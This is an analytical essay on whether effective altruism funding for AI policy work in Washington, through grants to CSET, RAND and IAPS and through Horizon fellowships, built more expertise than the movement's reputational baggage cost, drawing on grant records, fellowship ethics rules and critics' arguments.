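# Whether effective altruism money built more AI policy expertise in Washington than its label cost

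## How effective altruism money came to pay for AI policy work

Effective altruism (EA) is a loosely organized movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find how money and time can do the most good. Its usual starting point is an argument the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. Singer argued that if it is right to ruin one's clothes to save a drowning child, as most people agree, it is also right to give up money and comforts to save lives in distant countries, because distance makes no moral difference. An AFP explainer that The Standard ran in October 2026 traces the movement's institutions to GiveWell and Giving What We Can. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which evaluates charities, in 2007. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least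 a tenth of their income.

Global poverty and factory farming are still two of EA's main causes. Its concern about AI came partly from the rationalists, a neighboring online community that shares many members with EA. Their central figure, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The concern also came from longtermism, the view developed by MacAskill and other EA philosophers that decisions made now should give heavy weight to the interests of people who may live far in the future. Anyone who accepts longtermism has a reason to spend money on preventing human extinction even if it is unlikely, because extinction would also rule out everyone who might have lived later.

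Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's best-known donors, then badly damaged its reputation. He said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away, and he championed EA in public while running FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. In November 2022, FTX could not meet a rush of customer withdrawals and filed for bankruptcy. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024. Because he had explained his career in EA's terms, critics could present the fraud as a product of the philosophy. His foundation had also begun to fund AI safety work, and he had been an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, so the scandal was more closely tied to AI safety than to the movement's malaria charities.

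Alexander Berger, who runs the funder at the center of this dispute, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that the EA label now carries "a lot of baggage". He did not say how much of it came from FTX, and later quarrels over AI make FTX's share hard to isolate. The movement's politics do not help it with a Republican administration either. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), which covers Trump officials' attacks on EA that September, cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of members leaned left.

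### One fortune under several names

Most of this money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation is Good Ventures. The couple met GiveWell's staff in 2011, and Karnofsky (2012) reported in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* that they aimed to give away most of their net worth within their lifetimes. GiveWell recommended charities with strong evidence behind them, mostly in global health, but the new partnership, GiveWell Labs, could consider any cause. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, it began to explore global catastrophic risks in 2013 and took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014.

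Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2016. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky judged the cause by the three tests Open Philanthropy applied to every cause: how important it is, how much others neglect it, and how much progress money can make on it. He put the chance of "transformative" AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, at 10% or more within 20 years. He noted that most existing groups working on the risks had ties to EA and that few of their people had much experience in mainstream AI research. He wanted institutions with strong policy expertise to work out how governments should respond to different scenarios, and he believed that the activities he had in mind would not duplicate other funders' work.

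In the same post, Karnofsky warned that it would be easy to do harm in this field while trying to do good. He worried that publicizing the risks could lead to crude media coverage and then to premature or counterproductive regulation. He did not discuss whether the funder's identity might become a liability.

A year later, however, Open Philanthropy did act on a concern of that kind, on GiveWell's behalf. When the two organizations separated in June 2017, Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, gave as one reason that Open Philanthropy's work was much more debatable than GiveWell's, and that he did not want it to undermine GiveWell's reputation as thorough and relatively uncontroversial. So the people in charge understood early that one organization's work can damage the reputation of another associated with it. The separation was not complete.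 According to a GiveWell (2017) page updated in December 2025, Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving and sits on GiveWell's board, while Hassenfeld sits on Coefficient Giving's.

Open Philanthropy became a limited liability company in 2017. It employed staff and recommended grants, but the money came from Good Ventures or from a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which a donor proposes gifts. This arrangement explains some of the confusing language about who "funded" what. Karnofsky wrote that the company form left room to recommend payments that a private foundation would find difficult. He did not rule out political contributions, though he expected the vast majority of recommendations to go to ordinary charities.

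In November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes an organization that had worked for most of its history as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", had begun to serve other donors, and was often confused with better-known organizations. It does not mention EA's reputation, which leaves open whether the new name was also meant to distance the organization from EA. The change was not a break with the movement. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving still funds much of EA's infrastructure, while many of its staff come from outside EA.

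Open Philanthropy had directed nearly $1 billion in grants by late 2019 and over $4 billion by mid-2025. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving reported over $1 billion for 2025, of which more than $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. Smith reports that the total had reached $7 billion by September 2026, with $2 billion expected for that year. Only part of this money goes to AI, so the $7 billion total greatly overstates the lobbying power it gives think tanks in Washington. Technical AI safety research, which is funded separately from policy work, received $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024, and much of the rest goes to global health and animal welfare.

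### How a private donor can pay for expertise in government

In the simplest arrangement, the experts work outside government. A donor gives a grant to a think tank, which hires researchers to publish papers, brief officials and testify when a committee invites them. US tax law allows charities to do all of this, but it limits how much they can lobby for or against bills and bars them from taking part in election campaigns.

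Placing the expert inside a government office takes more care, because federal law generally forbids officials to take a private salary for public work. For federal agencies, the main exception is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA), which lets an agency borrow an employee from a state government, a university or an eligible nonprofit. *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the government's central personnel office (OPM), requires the nonprofit to have employed the person in a career position for at least 90 days and the agency to certify that the nonprofit is eligible. To qualify, the nonprofit must, among other things, provide advice, research, education or similar services to governments or universities as one of its principal functions. The parties then sign a written agreement for up to two years, which they can extend for up to two more, and the agency may pay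 all, some or none of the cost. If it pays none, the nonprofit pays the salary and can use a philanthropic grant to cover it.

Federal conflict-of-interest laws still apply to the borrowed employee, who may not, for example, take part in a matter in which the home organization has a financial interest. OPM's list of applicable laws includes section 209, the criminal ban on outside pay for government services. Presumably the ban doesn't cover pay authorized by an IPA agreement, since an agency could not otherwise pay "none" of the cost. It would cover a donor who topped up an official's salary without such an agreement.

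OPM's guidance is an imperfect fit for fellowship programs because it describes assignments as a way to benefit the two organizations and warns agencies not to use them to help people change careers. In 2021, Open Philanthropy advertised a technology policy fellowship for people interested in "exploring or building a career" in US policy. This does not show that any placement broke a rule, and agencies have other ways to take people on. But a critic who calls such a program a talent pipeline describes its purpose fairly.

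None of this applies to congressional offices. eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, the regulation that implements the act, defines federal agencies to include executive agencies, military departments, the courts, and some bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. It does not list the offices and committees of the House and Senate. A fellow in a senator's office serves under the Senate's own ethics rules, so a complaint that such a fellow "abused the IPA" is legally mistaken.

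House members may not run their offices on private contributions, and since 1977 that ban has covered free labor as well as money. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) lists an exception for fellowships that mainly benefit the fellow's education and give no undue advantage to special interests. The manual defines a fellow as someone in an established mid-career program whose usual employer keeps paying their salary. Members may choose their fellows but may not raise money for a program that places fellows in their own offices. An office also may not assign a fellow duties that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor, beyond the fellow's own learning. In the manual's example, a scientist on a drug company's payroll may spend a year with the Science Committee as long as she does not work on legislation that directly benefits the company.

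The Senate's guidance is more explicit about philanthropy. The Senate Ethics Committee (2021) names a foundation as an example of an outside sponsor and leaves the supervising senator to judge whether the program is mainly educational. The standing rules in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* also require the supervisor to report who pays the fellow and how much. The House had no equivalent requirement when the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, published *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*. POGO examined 442 Senate reports from April 2016 to July 2018 and found that about 14% did not name the source of the fellow's pay.

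These conflict rules fit a company much better than a foundation with a cause. According to POGO's *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, a Senate fellow may not work on issues related to the interest of the "company or industry" that provides the funding. A drug company has a clear interest in a patent bill. But a foundation that wants the government to take AI catastrophe seriously sells nothing, so on a narrow reading its fellow may draft AI legislation. A broad reading of the House's phrase "indirect benefit" would keep the same fellow from almost all AI work, which would defeat the purpose of lending Congress an AI specialist. When a foundation pays a fellow through an intermediary, a disclosure form may correctly name the intermediary but leave out the foundation.

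Open Philanthropy's 2021 program used all of these routes. It offered full-time placements in executive agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, most for a year and renewable for a second. It paid some fellows directly through a scholarship grant and others through a think tank or partner organization, depending mainly on what the host required. Open Philanthropy cited as precedents the fellowships run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science and TechCongress. In 2019, 100 offices were interested in the association's 30 congressional fellows, and in 2020 TechCongress fellows received seven offers each. Congressional offices evidently wanted more technical help than they were getting and were used to letting outsiders pay for it.

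### What the balance compares

That the arrangement was lawful does not show that it was wise. Whether the money was worth its reputational price depends on two quantities, and each requires a subtraction:

- The benefit is the policy capacity that the money built, minus the capacity that other funders would have supplied anyway. Capacity here means people with relevant expertise, the institutions that employ them, and the research and access that they bring to government decisions.
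- The cost is the influence that these people and their allies lost, minus the influence that they would have lost without the label, that is, without a public identification with EA or its money.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that effective altruism money put ten AI specialists into Washington jobs, and that other foundations would have paid for four of them. The money then added six specialists. Suppose also that hostile officials kept the ten out of five important meetings, but would have kept them out of three anyway because the officials opposed AI regulation whoever proposed it. The effective altruism label then lost them two meetings. A defender who counts all ten specialists, or a critic who counts all five meetings, can make a close comparison look one-sided.

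After both subtractions, six specialists remain to be weighed against two meetings, with no common unit for comparing them. Both could be converted into effects on policy, such as a change in the chance that a bill passes, but that requires knowing what the specialists and the meetings would have accomplished. Even then, people who disagree about the bill would disagree about whether the same effect was a benefit or a harm. In announcing its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) acknowledges that philanthropy has no single measure of value, and that for goals such as lowering the risk of a catastrophe it relies more on qualitative comparison than on formal cost-effectiveness estimates.

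Weighing the expertise gained against the harm done by the label takes judgment except in two extreme cases, where the comparison doesn't need a common unit. If officials would have shut out the people this money funded even without the label, then the label did almost no harm, and even a modest gain in expertise justifies the money. But even a small reputational loss is too much if other funders would have supplied nearly all of the expertise.

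The answer also depends on what the funding is compared with. Without the money, Washington would have had neither the additional specialists nor the label they carried. If the money had come less directly, through more donors or with fuller disclosure, most of the specialists might still have been there, with a weaker association with effective altruism. Someone can therefore think that the money was well worth giving and that much of the damage to reputation was avoidable.

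## The case that the money built Washington's frontier AI expertise

The case for the money begins with its timing. In January 2019, almost four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argues that officials would face more frequent demands to act if AI kept advancing quickly. Whether their actions helped or hurt would depend on details nobody could foresee in 2019, so Open Philanthropy wanted well-informed advisers in place beforehand.

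Congress did come under that pressure. By September 2023 senators were meeting technology executives and AI researchers behind closed doors, and two senators had proposed licensing advanced AI, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). In June 2026 two House members released a draft framework for frontier models, nearly 270 pages long, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. CSET had more than four years to hire staff and get to know officials before the rush of 2023, but new groups without that head start could still get meetings quickly. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which opened in August 2023 with money from anonymous donors, had met two dozen lawmakers by October.

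### The institutions and their grants

Open Philanthropy hoped that CSET would change how national security officials thought about technology. It believed they often focused too much on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and can make arms races worse. The center therefore needed people those officials already respected. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the intelligence agencies' research organization, IARPA, and sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. Open Philanthropy wrote that he broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good.

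Open Philanthropy considered Matheny so important to the plan that it said it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He left for the Biden White House and later became chief executive of RAND, but Open Philanthropy kept funding CSET under his successor, Dewey Murdick. This supports the defenders' case because it suggests the money had built an institution that could outlast its founder.

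By the time of its large 2021 grant, CSET said it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports. Its work had been cited by the White House, the Congressional Research Service and think tanks of different political leanings, including Brookings and the American Enterprise Institute. Former staff had moved to the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. Murdick argued that the form of the funding mattered as well as the amount, because researchers could choose the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. This is CSET's own account, from an announcement that thanked its funders, but outsiders can check staff numbers and job moves fairly easily.

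The 2021 grant was $38.92 million over three years, not the $42 million given by Politico and CSET's announcement. The lower figure comes from Open Philanthropy's record, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* confirms the amount and date. Open Philanthropy had also recommended a separate $8 million that January. The $42 million figure matches neither 2021 grant nor their sum, and these records don't explain the difference. The three grants total $101.9 million, which fits CSET's statement that its total funding for 2019 to 2025 had passed $100 million.

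RAND had advised the government since the 1940s. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million for research on potential risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity, and let Matheny decide how to spend both. A defender would call this an efficient way to add expertise, because RAND already had the contacts and standing that a new think tank has to build. A spokesman told Politico that RAND's guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its findings.

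The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank, also existed before Open Philanthropy took an interest in AI. Open Philanthropy has given it several grants to study the dangers of advanced AI, including one in 2020 for the researcher Paul Scharre. It also paid for outreach about *Technology Roulette*, a report on technological risk that the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig wrote for CNAS. Danzig already had the expertise, and the money helped more people hear about his work.

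The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is newer and works more narrowly on frontier AI, covering AI standards, international agreements and the governance of computing power. It began publishing in September 2023 with funding from Rethink Priorities, an EA-linked think tank that had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy the year before to study AI governance. By 2025 IAPS was receiving large grants of its own, including $11.5 million over two years, according to a grant record reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*.

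Horizon, the fellowship organization, began with about $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Good Ventures gave it another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures supplied about 39% of that total. Moskovitz and Tuna's true share may be higher, because a tax filing would list any gift from a donor-advised fund under the name of the charity that holds the fund.

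| Recipient | Year | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million over five years | Launch of the center | Open Philanthropy |
| CNAS | 2020 | Politico gives no figure | Paul Scharre's work on advanced AI | Politico |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.92 million over three years | General support, particularly for work on security and AI | Open Philanthropy |
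| Rethink Priorities, which then funded IAPS | 2022 | $2.7 million | Study of AI governance | Matsakis |
| Horizon | 2022 | About $2.9 million | First group of fellows | Washington Examiner |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Research on potential risks from advanced AI | Politico |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity research | Politico |
| Horizon | 2023 | $11.8 million | Support for the new nonprofit | Washington Examiner |
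| IAPS | 2025 | $11.5 million over two years | General support | Longterm Wiki |

The known amounts add up to about $146 million, and CSET received about 70% of it. The total is incomplete. It omits an earlier grant to IAPS in April 2024, for example, and several to CNAS. But the largest known investment went to a center whose founding staff came mostly from national security, which doesn't closely match the picture of a fund for "doomers", hostile critics' term for people who warn of AI catastrophe.

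Coefficient Giving has since invited applications from people and groups it does not already know. Its *Request for Proposals*, which closed in January 2026, sought bids for research, training programs and general support in six areas of AI governance. The funder preferred to start new recipients at $200,000 to $2 million a year, and it expected its giving to AI governance to keep growing in 2026. Applicants could let it share their proposals with more than 20 other philanthropists. Work was eligible only if it was likely to have major relevance to global catastrophe. Any expertise this money builds will therefore be in one part of AI policy, and people who study hiring algorithms or copyright would need other funders.

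### How the Horizon fellowship works

The idea for Horizon came out of hiring at CSET. Remco Zwetsloot, who helped launch the center and led its research on the AI workforce, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that many applicants knew the technology well but had no policy experience. Hiring them was risky, and it was often easier to teach policy people the basics of AI. He recalled that when he tried to advise the technical applicants, he found few programs to send them to (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023). Open Philanthropy hosted the Horizon fellowship for its first round while he set up a separate nonprofit.

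Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) includes Horizon's call for its 2027 fellows. Applicants choose the executive branch, Congress or a think tank. They answer written questions, sit interviews, supply references and do a short paid work test. They need to know their technology but do not need a policy background. Horizon plans to make most of its offers by the end of November 2026. It has said that it does not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that the program valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview.

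Training runs from January to March. It is part-time and remote, so fellows can keep their jobs. It covers how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, and ends with a weekend in Washington, where fellows meet people already working in the field.

The matching stage follows in April and May, when fellows choose which offices and organizations to approach and Horizon helps with introductions, applications and interview practice. Horizon reports that nearly all fellows find a host and that most receive several offers. No senator has to take a Horizon fellow, but in autumn 2023 the three senators who led on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had one working on AI or biosecurity. Not having to pay the fellows must have made it easier for these offices to take them.

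Most placements begin in the summer. The host supervises and directs the work, and Horizon pays the fellow. Junior fellows, who may work only at think tanks, serve six months on a base salary of $78,000 a year. Fellows and senior fellows serve 12 months and may stay for a second term. Fellows receive $130,000, and senior fellows receive at least $190,000. The senior tier is new this year and is for people with about 12 or more years of experience. All three groups also get $17,000 for benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. A mid-level fellow can cost Horizon $153,000 in the first year, before it pays for any training or staff.

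These salaries have risen since 2023, when most fellows earned $105,000 and junior fellows $70,000. Zwetsloot warned then against paying too much, because Horizon wanted people who would later accept a government salary. The new senior tier will make that rule somewhat harder to follow.

Horizon has grown quickly. It had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and planned to train and place 35 more in 2026, its largest group yet, according to a January 2026 job posting, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). If all 35 found hosts, the total is now at least 115. Horizon's part-time Career Accelerator gives mentoring and grants of up to $100,000 to people looking for AI policy work. It served more than 60 participants in its first two rounds, and Horizon wanted to reach at least 100 to 150 a year.

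More than 90% of former Horizon fellows have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government, according to Horizon's 2026 call for applicants. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation by a charity that advises donors, put the figure at 100% when Horizon had placed a little over 50 people. One would expect a small decline as a program grows. Two-thirds of the graduates of TechCongress, an older program that places technologists in congressional offices, have moved into public service and nonprofits, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). The two programs define success differently, and some of the gap must come from selection, because Horizon deliberately picks people who want a policy career. However, a funder that wants people to stay would regard good selection as part of what it pays for.

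Horizon's call lists past hosts, such as the Senate Commerce Committee and the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, but doesn't sort them by party. In 2025 the Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The count is small, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Horizon staffs only one party. Horizon has also placed fellows at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-of-center think tank, and ran a joint workshop with it in 2026. Harvard's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026) notes that many past participants went on to the Horizon Fellowship or to FAI's own Conservative AI Policy Fellowship.

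### The vacuum that the money filled

Defenders say Washington had too few people who understood AI, and that effective altruism money supplied some of them when almost nobody else did. "There's huge demand for policy analysis but very little supply," Matheny said when CSET opened, as quoted in *Georgetown launches think tank on security and emerging technology*. Founders Pledge reports that less than 1% of AI PhD graduates enter government, which it blames on slow hiring, a process outsiders find hard to navigate, and pay far below what companies offer. It also quotes Republican senator Ted Cruz saying Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI.

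Politico reported that the network's critics and supporters both see it as largely a product of Washington's acute lack of staff with technical expertise. This is a useful concession from an article otherwise hostile to Open Philanthropy, but it is the reporter's summary. The person quoted in support is Zwetsloot, who says that in an ideal world every relevant office would have its own permanent specialists and programs like his would no longer be necessary.

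People could agree that offices lacked AI expertise and still disagree about which kind they needed. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the funded experts would draw lawmakers toward speculative dangers and away from bias, misinformation and privacy, which she considered more pressing. An office with no AI specialist might have gained as much from someone who shared her priorities. The shortage explains why so many offices took the fellows and supports the claim that the fellows were useful, but it doesn't show that expertise in catastrophic risk was what those offices lacked most.

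The defenders' better argument is that the alternative was to rely on the companies for expertise. Transformer reports that when congressional staff do not understand the technology, company briefings fill the gap. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million and Meta spent $26 million. Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at FAI, gives the example of Nvidia, which employs plenty of people who understand chips but makes its money selling them. An analyst paid by a foundation has no such stake in export rules. Critics dispute how independent of the industry this particular foundation was, given its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

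Seven years after the CSET grant, the shortage is still there. Hammond told Transformer in 2026 that technical talent is scarce overall, "but especially on the right". The more likely explanation is that demand grew faster than any foundation could train people, since AI now comes up in nearly every policy debate, though a critic could conclude that the money failed to do what its supporters credit it with. Zwetsloot had already said in 2023 that fellowships were too small to meet the need and that the government had to build the capacity in-house.

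### Did the money build "most" of it?

To show that the money built most of Washington's frontier AI expertise, and not just a great deal of it, someone would have to count the specialists whose posts depend on this money and divide by the number of people in Washington who advise on the same subject. The available figures roughly describe the first group but don't cover the second.

CSET had more than 50 staff in 2021, and Horizon has placed about 115 people. Adding the two figures would double-count some Horizon fellows who have worked at CSET. Not all of these people work on frontier AI, either. Many Horizon fellows are biotechnology specialists, and one of the achievements Zwetsloot mentioned in 2023 was a fellow's work on the government's free COVID test and mask program. Others were studying Russian biotechnology or digital infrastructure in Africa.

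The second group is much harder to count. It includes specialists at government agencies such as IARPA and the defense research agency DARPA, some of whom were funding AI research long before Open Philanthropy existed. It also includes university researchers who advise officials without belonging to a think tank, and the lobbyists and policy staff of AI companies, which employ many of the people who know frontier models best. Lobbying totals are no substitute for a headcount, partly because Google and Meta lobby on many other subjects. Still, once all of these people are counted, it is very unlikely that one philanthropy paid for most of them.

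Placements in Congress allow a rough comparison of TechCongress and Horizon. Roll Call reports that TechCongress has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices over 11 years, and TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 more in its 2026 group. The Washington Examiner counted 15 Horizon fellows in congressional offices over Horizon's whole history. Most of the technologists whom these two programs have sent to Congress therefore came from TechCongress. But some of them worked on broadband or small business policy, so the split among AI specialists could be quite different.

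The evidence on testimony is a set of examples. Murdick of CSET and Jeff Alstott of RAND testified together at a Senate hearing on long-term AI risks in September 2023, and Matheny appeared before the House Science Committee. Politico chose these cases because it was writing about the network, so they show that people the network funded had access to Congress, but not what share of the witnesses they made up. Measuring that share would require listing every witness at hearings on frontier AI over some period and recording who paid for their work. Published reports raise a similar problem. CSET's 120 reports are a large output, but nobody outside government can count the internal memos and company briefings that officials read alongside them. Lists of alumni in government posts have no comparison group, since they leave out officials who learned about AI in some other way.

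Effective altruism money probably paid for more than half of the 2023 capacity of independent Washington organizations that concentrate on severe risks from frontier AI. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* described CSET at its launch as the largest center of its kind in the country, and Politico found that Open Philanthropy funded it "almost entirely". The exceptions were small, such as the $2 million grant for CSET's cybersecurity program listed in the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*. Matsakis reported that most of the AI policy think tanks that had recently appeared in Washington had links to EA, but those links were not always grants. For example, Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups she described, was funded entirely by its co-founder, Eric Gastfriend, who had once helped start an EA student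 group at Harvard. Matsakis called Open Philanthropy "one of the most prominent" backers of technology policy work, which does not mean it provided most of the funding.

Even the narrower claim is about who paid for the experts, which doesn't show that the money built their expertise. Among CSET's founding staff, William Hannas had been the CIA's main open-source analyst of Chinese science and technology, Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon, and James Baker had been chief judge of the military's highest court. Ben Buchanan had already published a book on cybersecurity and was teaching at Georgetown. They were already experts when Open Philanthropy gave them a place to work together, though it may have turned some of them toward AI. That has some value, but counting them as new expertise would credit the grant with careers that other employers, many of them in government,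 had already paid for. The same is true of Scharre at CNAS and of Alstott, who had worked in the Biden White House before he joined RAND.

The money is more likely to have made policy careers possible for younger staff and Horizon fellows. Many of the fellows were engineers or scientists with no background in government. Most probably understood AI or biology before they joined Horizon, so the program added policy training and a way into government. All the fellows Founders Pledge interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. This is the most direct evidence there is, but it comes from a handful of people whose salaries the program had paid, and it doesn't show how many of them would have entered public service without it.

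Some of the money also had effects beyond the jobs it paid for directly. The Washington Examiner notes that both Horizon's co-founder, Zwetsloot, and its senior director for programs came from CSET. If the 2019 grant had not brought Zwetsloot into contact with applicants whom think tanks were reluctant to hire, Horizon might not exist. A fair account of CSET's value would therefore include some of Horizon's fellows, whom counts of staff and reports leave out.

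Horizon's newest program, by contrast, targets people who already have a background in government or policy. The AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which took applications until July 2026, places experienced professionals in executive branch offices as quickly as possible. These fellows may be more useful than newcomers to an agency in a hurry, but they will add more to Horizon's placement count than to the number of people in Washington who know how to make policy.

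## The case that the label and the ties did more harm

Critics of the funding mostly accept that it brought many people into Washington's AI debate. They object to this, but they want different things. Ethics watchdogs want fuller disclosure and limits on who may pay for congressional staff. Some academic researchers want Congress to address the harms AI already causes. Technology investors and Trump administration figures, above all David Sacks, want less regulation and blame one set of donors for the demand for regulation. A response that satisfies one group may do nothing for another. If Horizon published every donor's name and share, the watchdogs would be happier, but Sacks would also find it easier to target donors.

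The critics also disagree about whether the expertise was a benefit. A watchdog can value the fellows' knowledge and still object to who pays them. The researchers and Sacks would consider much of that expertise harmful, because they think the experts pushed Congress in the wrong direction.

### Who pays for congressional staff

The watchdogs' case rests largely on Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Tim Stretton, who directed POGO's work on congressional oversight, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a specific policy interest, and should not draft bills or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. Open Philanthropy wanted the government to act on catastrophic AI risk, had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and paid for Horizon fellows who worked on AI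 in Congress. Stretton concluded that this was a conflict of interest, and described it as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress".

Some fellows worked close to legislation. Open Philanthropy's website said fellows would help draft it, and photographs show at least two of them inside a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. Another went straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was then proposing licenses for advanced AI. His spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with the plan. The Washington Examiner later found that Horizon's profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee described her as "supporting export controls", a policy many effective altruists favor.

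Zwetsloot replied that Horizon does not pursue particular policy goals or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said it had taken no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while it hosted the program. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said that its fellow always worked under senior aides. These are reasonable answers to a charge that Horizon or Open Philanthropy directed the fellows' work. But Stretton's rule depends on who pays and what the fellow works on, so a fellow who never spoke to Open Philanthropy could still break it.

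Stretton overstated his case when he called the fellows the industry's staffers, since a foundation paid their salaries and only one of the fellows Politico described had come from an AI company. His rule would also exclude many other programs, because few foundations pay for technology fellows without caring about technology policy. But he was right that the funder had policy interests, and these have since become more explicit. In July 2026, the funder, Coefficient Giving, hired Caleb Watney, the co-founder of a think tank it had funded, to oversee its US AI policy work and government relations (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026).

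Horizon denies that it screens applicants for their beliefs. Open Philanthropy's 2022 invitation to applicants who shared its interest in catastrophic risk doesn't contradict that, because inviting one kind of applicant doesn't mean rejecting the others. But Politico noted that the wording was no longer on Horizon's page about the fellowship, and a program can end up with like-minded fellows without screening, because people who worry about AI catastrophe are more likely to apply. The best evidence against a uniform group would be fellows who publicly disagree with the funder. The Washington Examiner reports that some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments and against overly burdensome AI regulation, but it names none of them, so it is hard to say whether they are a few exceptions or a sizable minority.

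David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned with disclosure. Lawmakers and the public need to know who backs a fellow to judge the fellow's advice, and Open Philanthropy paid for the fellows through a little-known organization. Skaggs therefore wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from, and he suspected an attempt to mask the program's ties. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy staff through a nominally independent foundation.

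The case that Horizon deliberately masked its ties is weak. It listed its fellows and their placements on its website, where Politico found many of them, and paying the salaries itself was an ordinary reason to become a separate organization. The case for disclosure is stronger. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Horizon has also received millions of dollars through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, whose donor-advised funds can hide the original donor.

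The watchdogs could also point to a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI that RAND's Jeff Alstott emailed in April 2023, the month of RAND's AI grant. He sent it to several members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group started by eBay's founder. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. A RAND spokesman said the plan was not yet final and that the funding had no bearing on RAND's recommendations. CSET likewise claimed "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and advice.

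There is no evidence that Open Philanthropy dictated a conclusion to either institution, but a funder doesn't need to do so when it already agrees with the people it funds. Matheny, who controlled both of RAND's 2023 grants, publicly recommended licensing that year. RAND's guidelines protect its researchers from pressure by a funder, but they don't prevent the funder from choosing recipients who share its views.

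### A short attention span

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, thought Congress might focus on AI only once. If so, lawmakers will legislate on the risks they hear about most during that time. Effective altruism money paid for many people to talk about extinction and bioweapons, and nobody paid for a comparable number to talk about bias, privacy or misinformation. He and Deborah Raji concluded that the money would push existing harms off the agenda.

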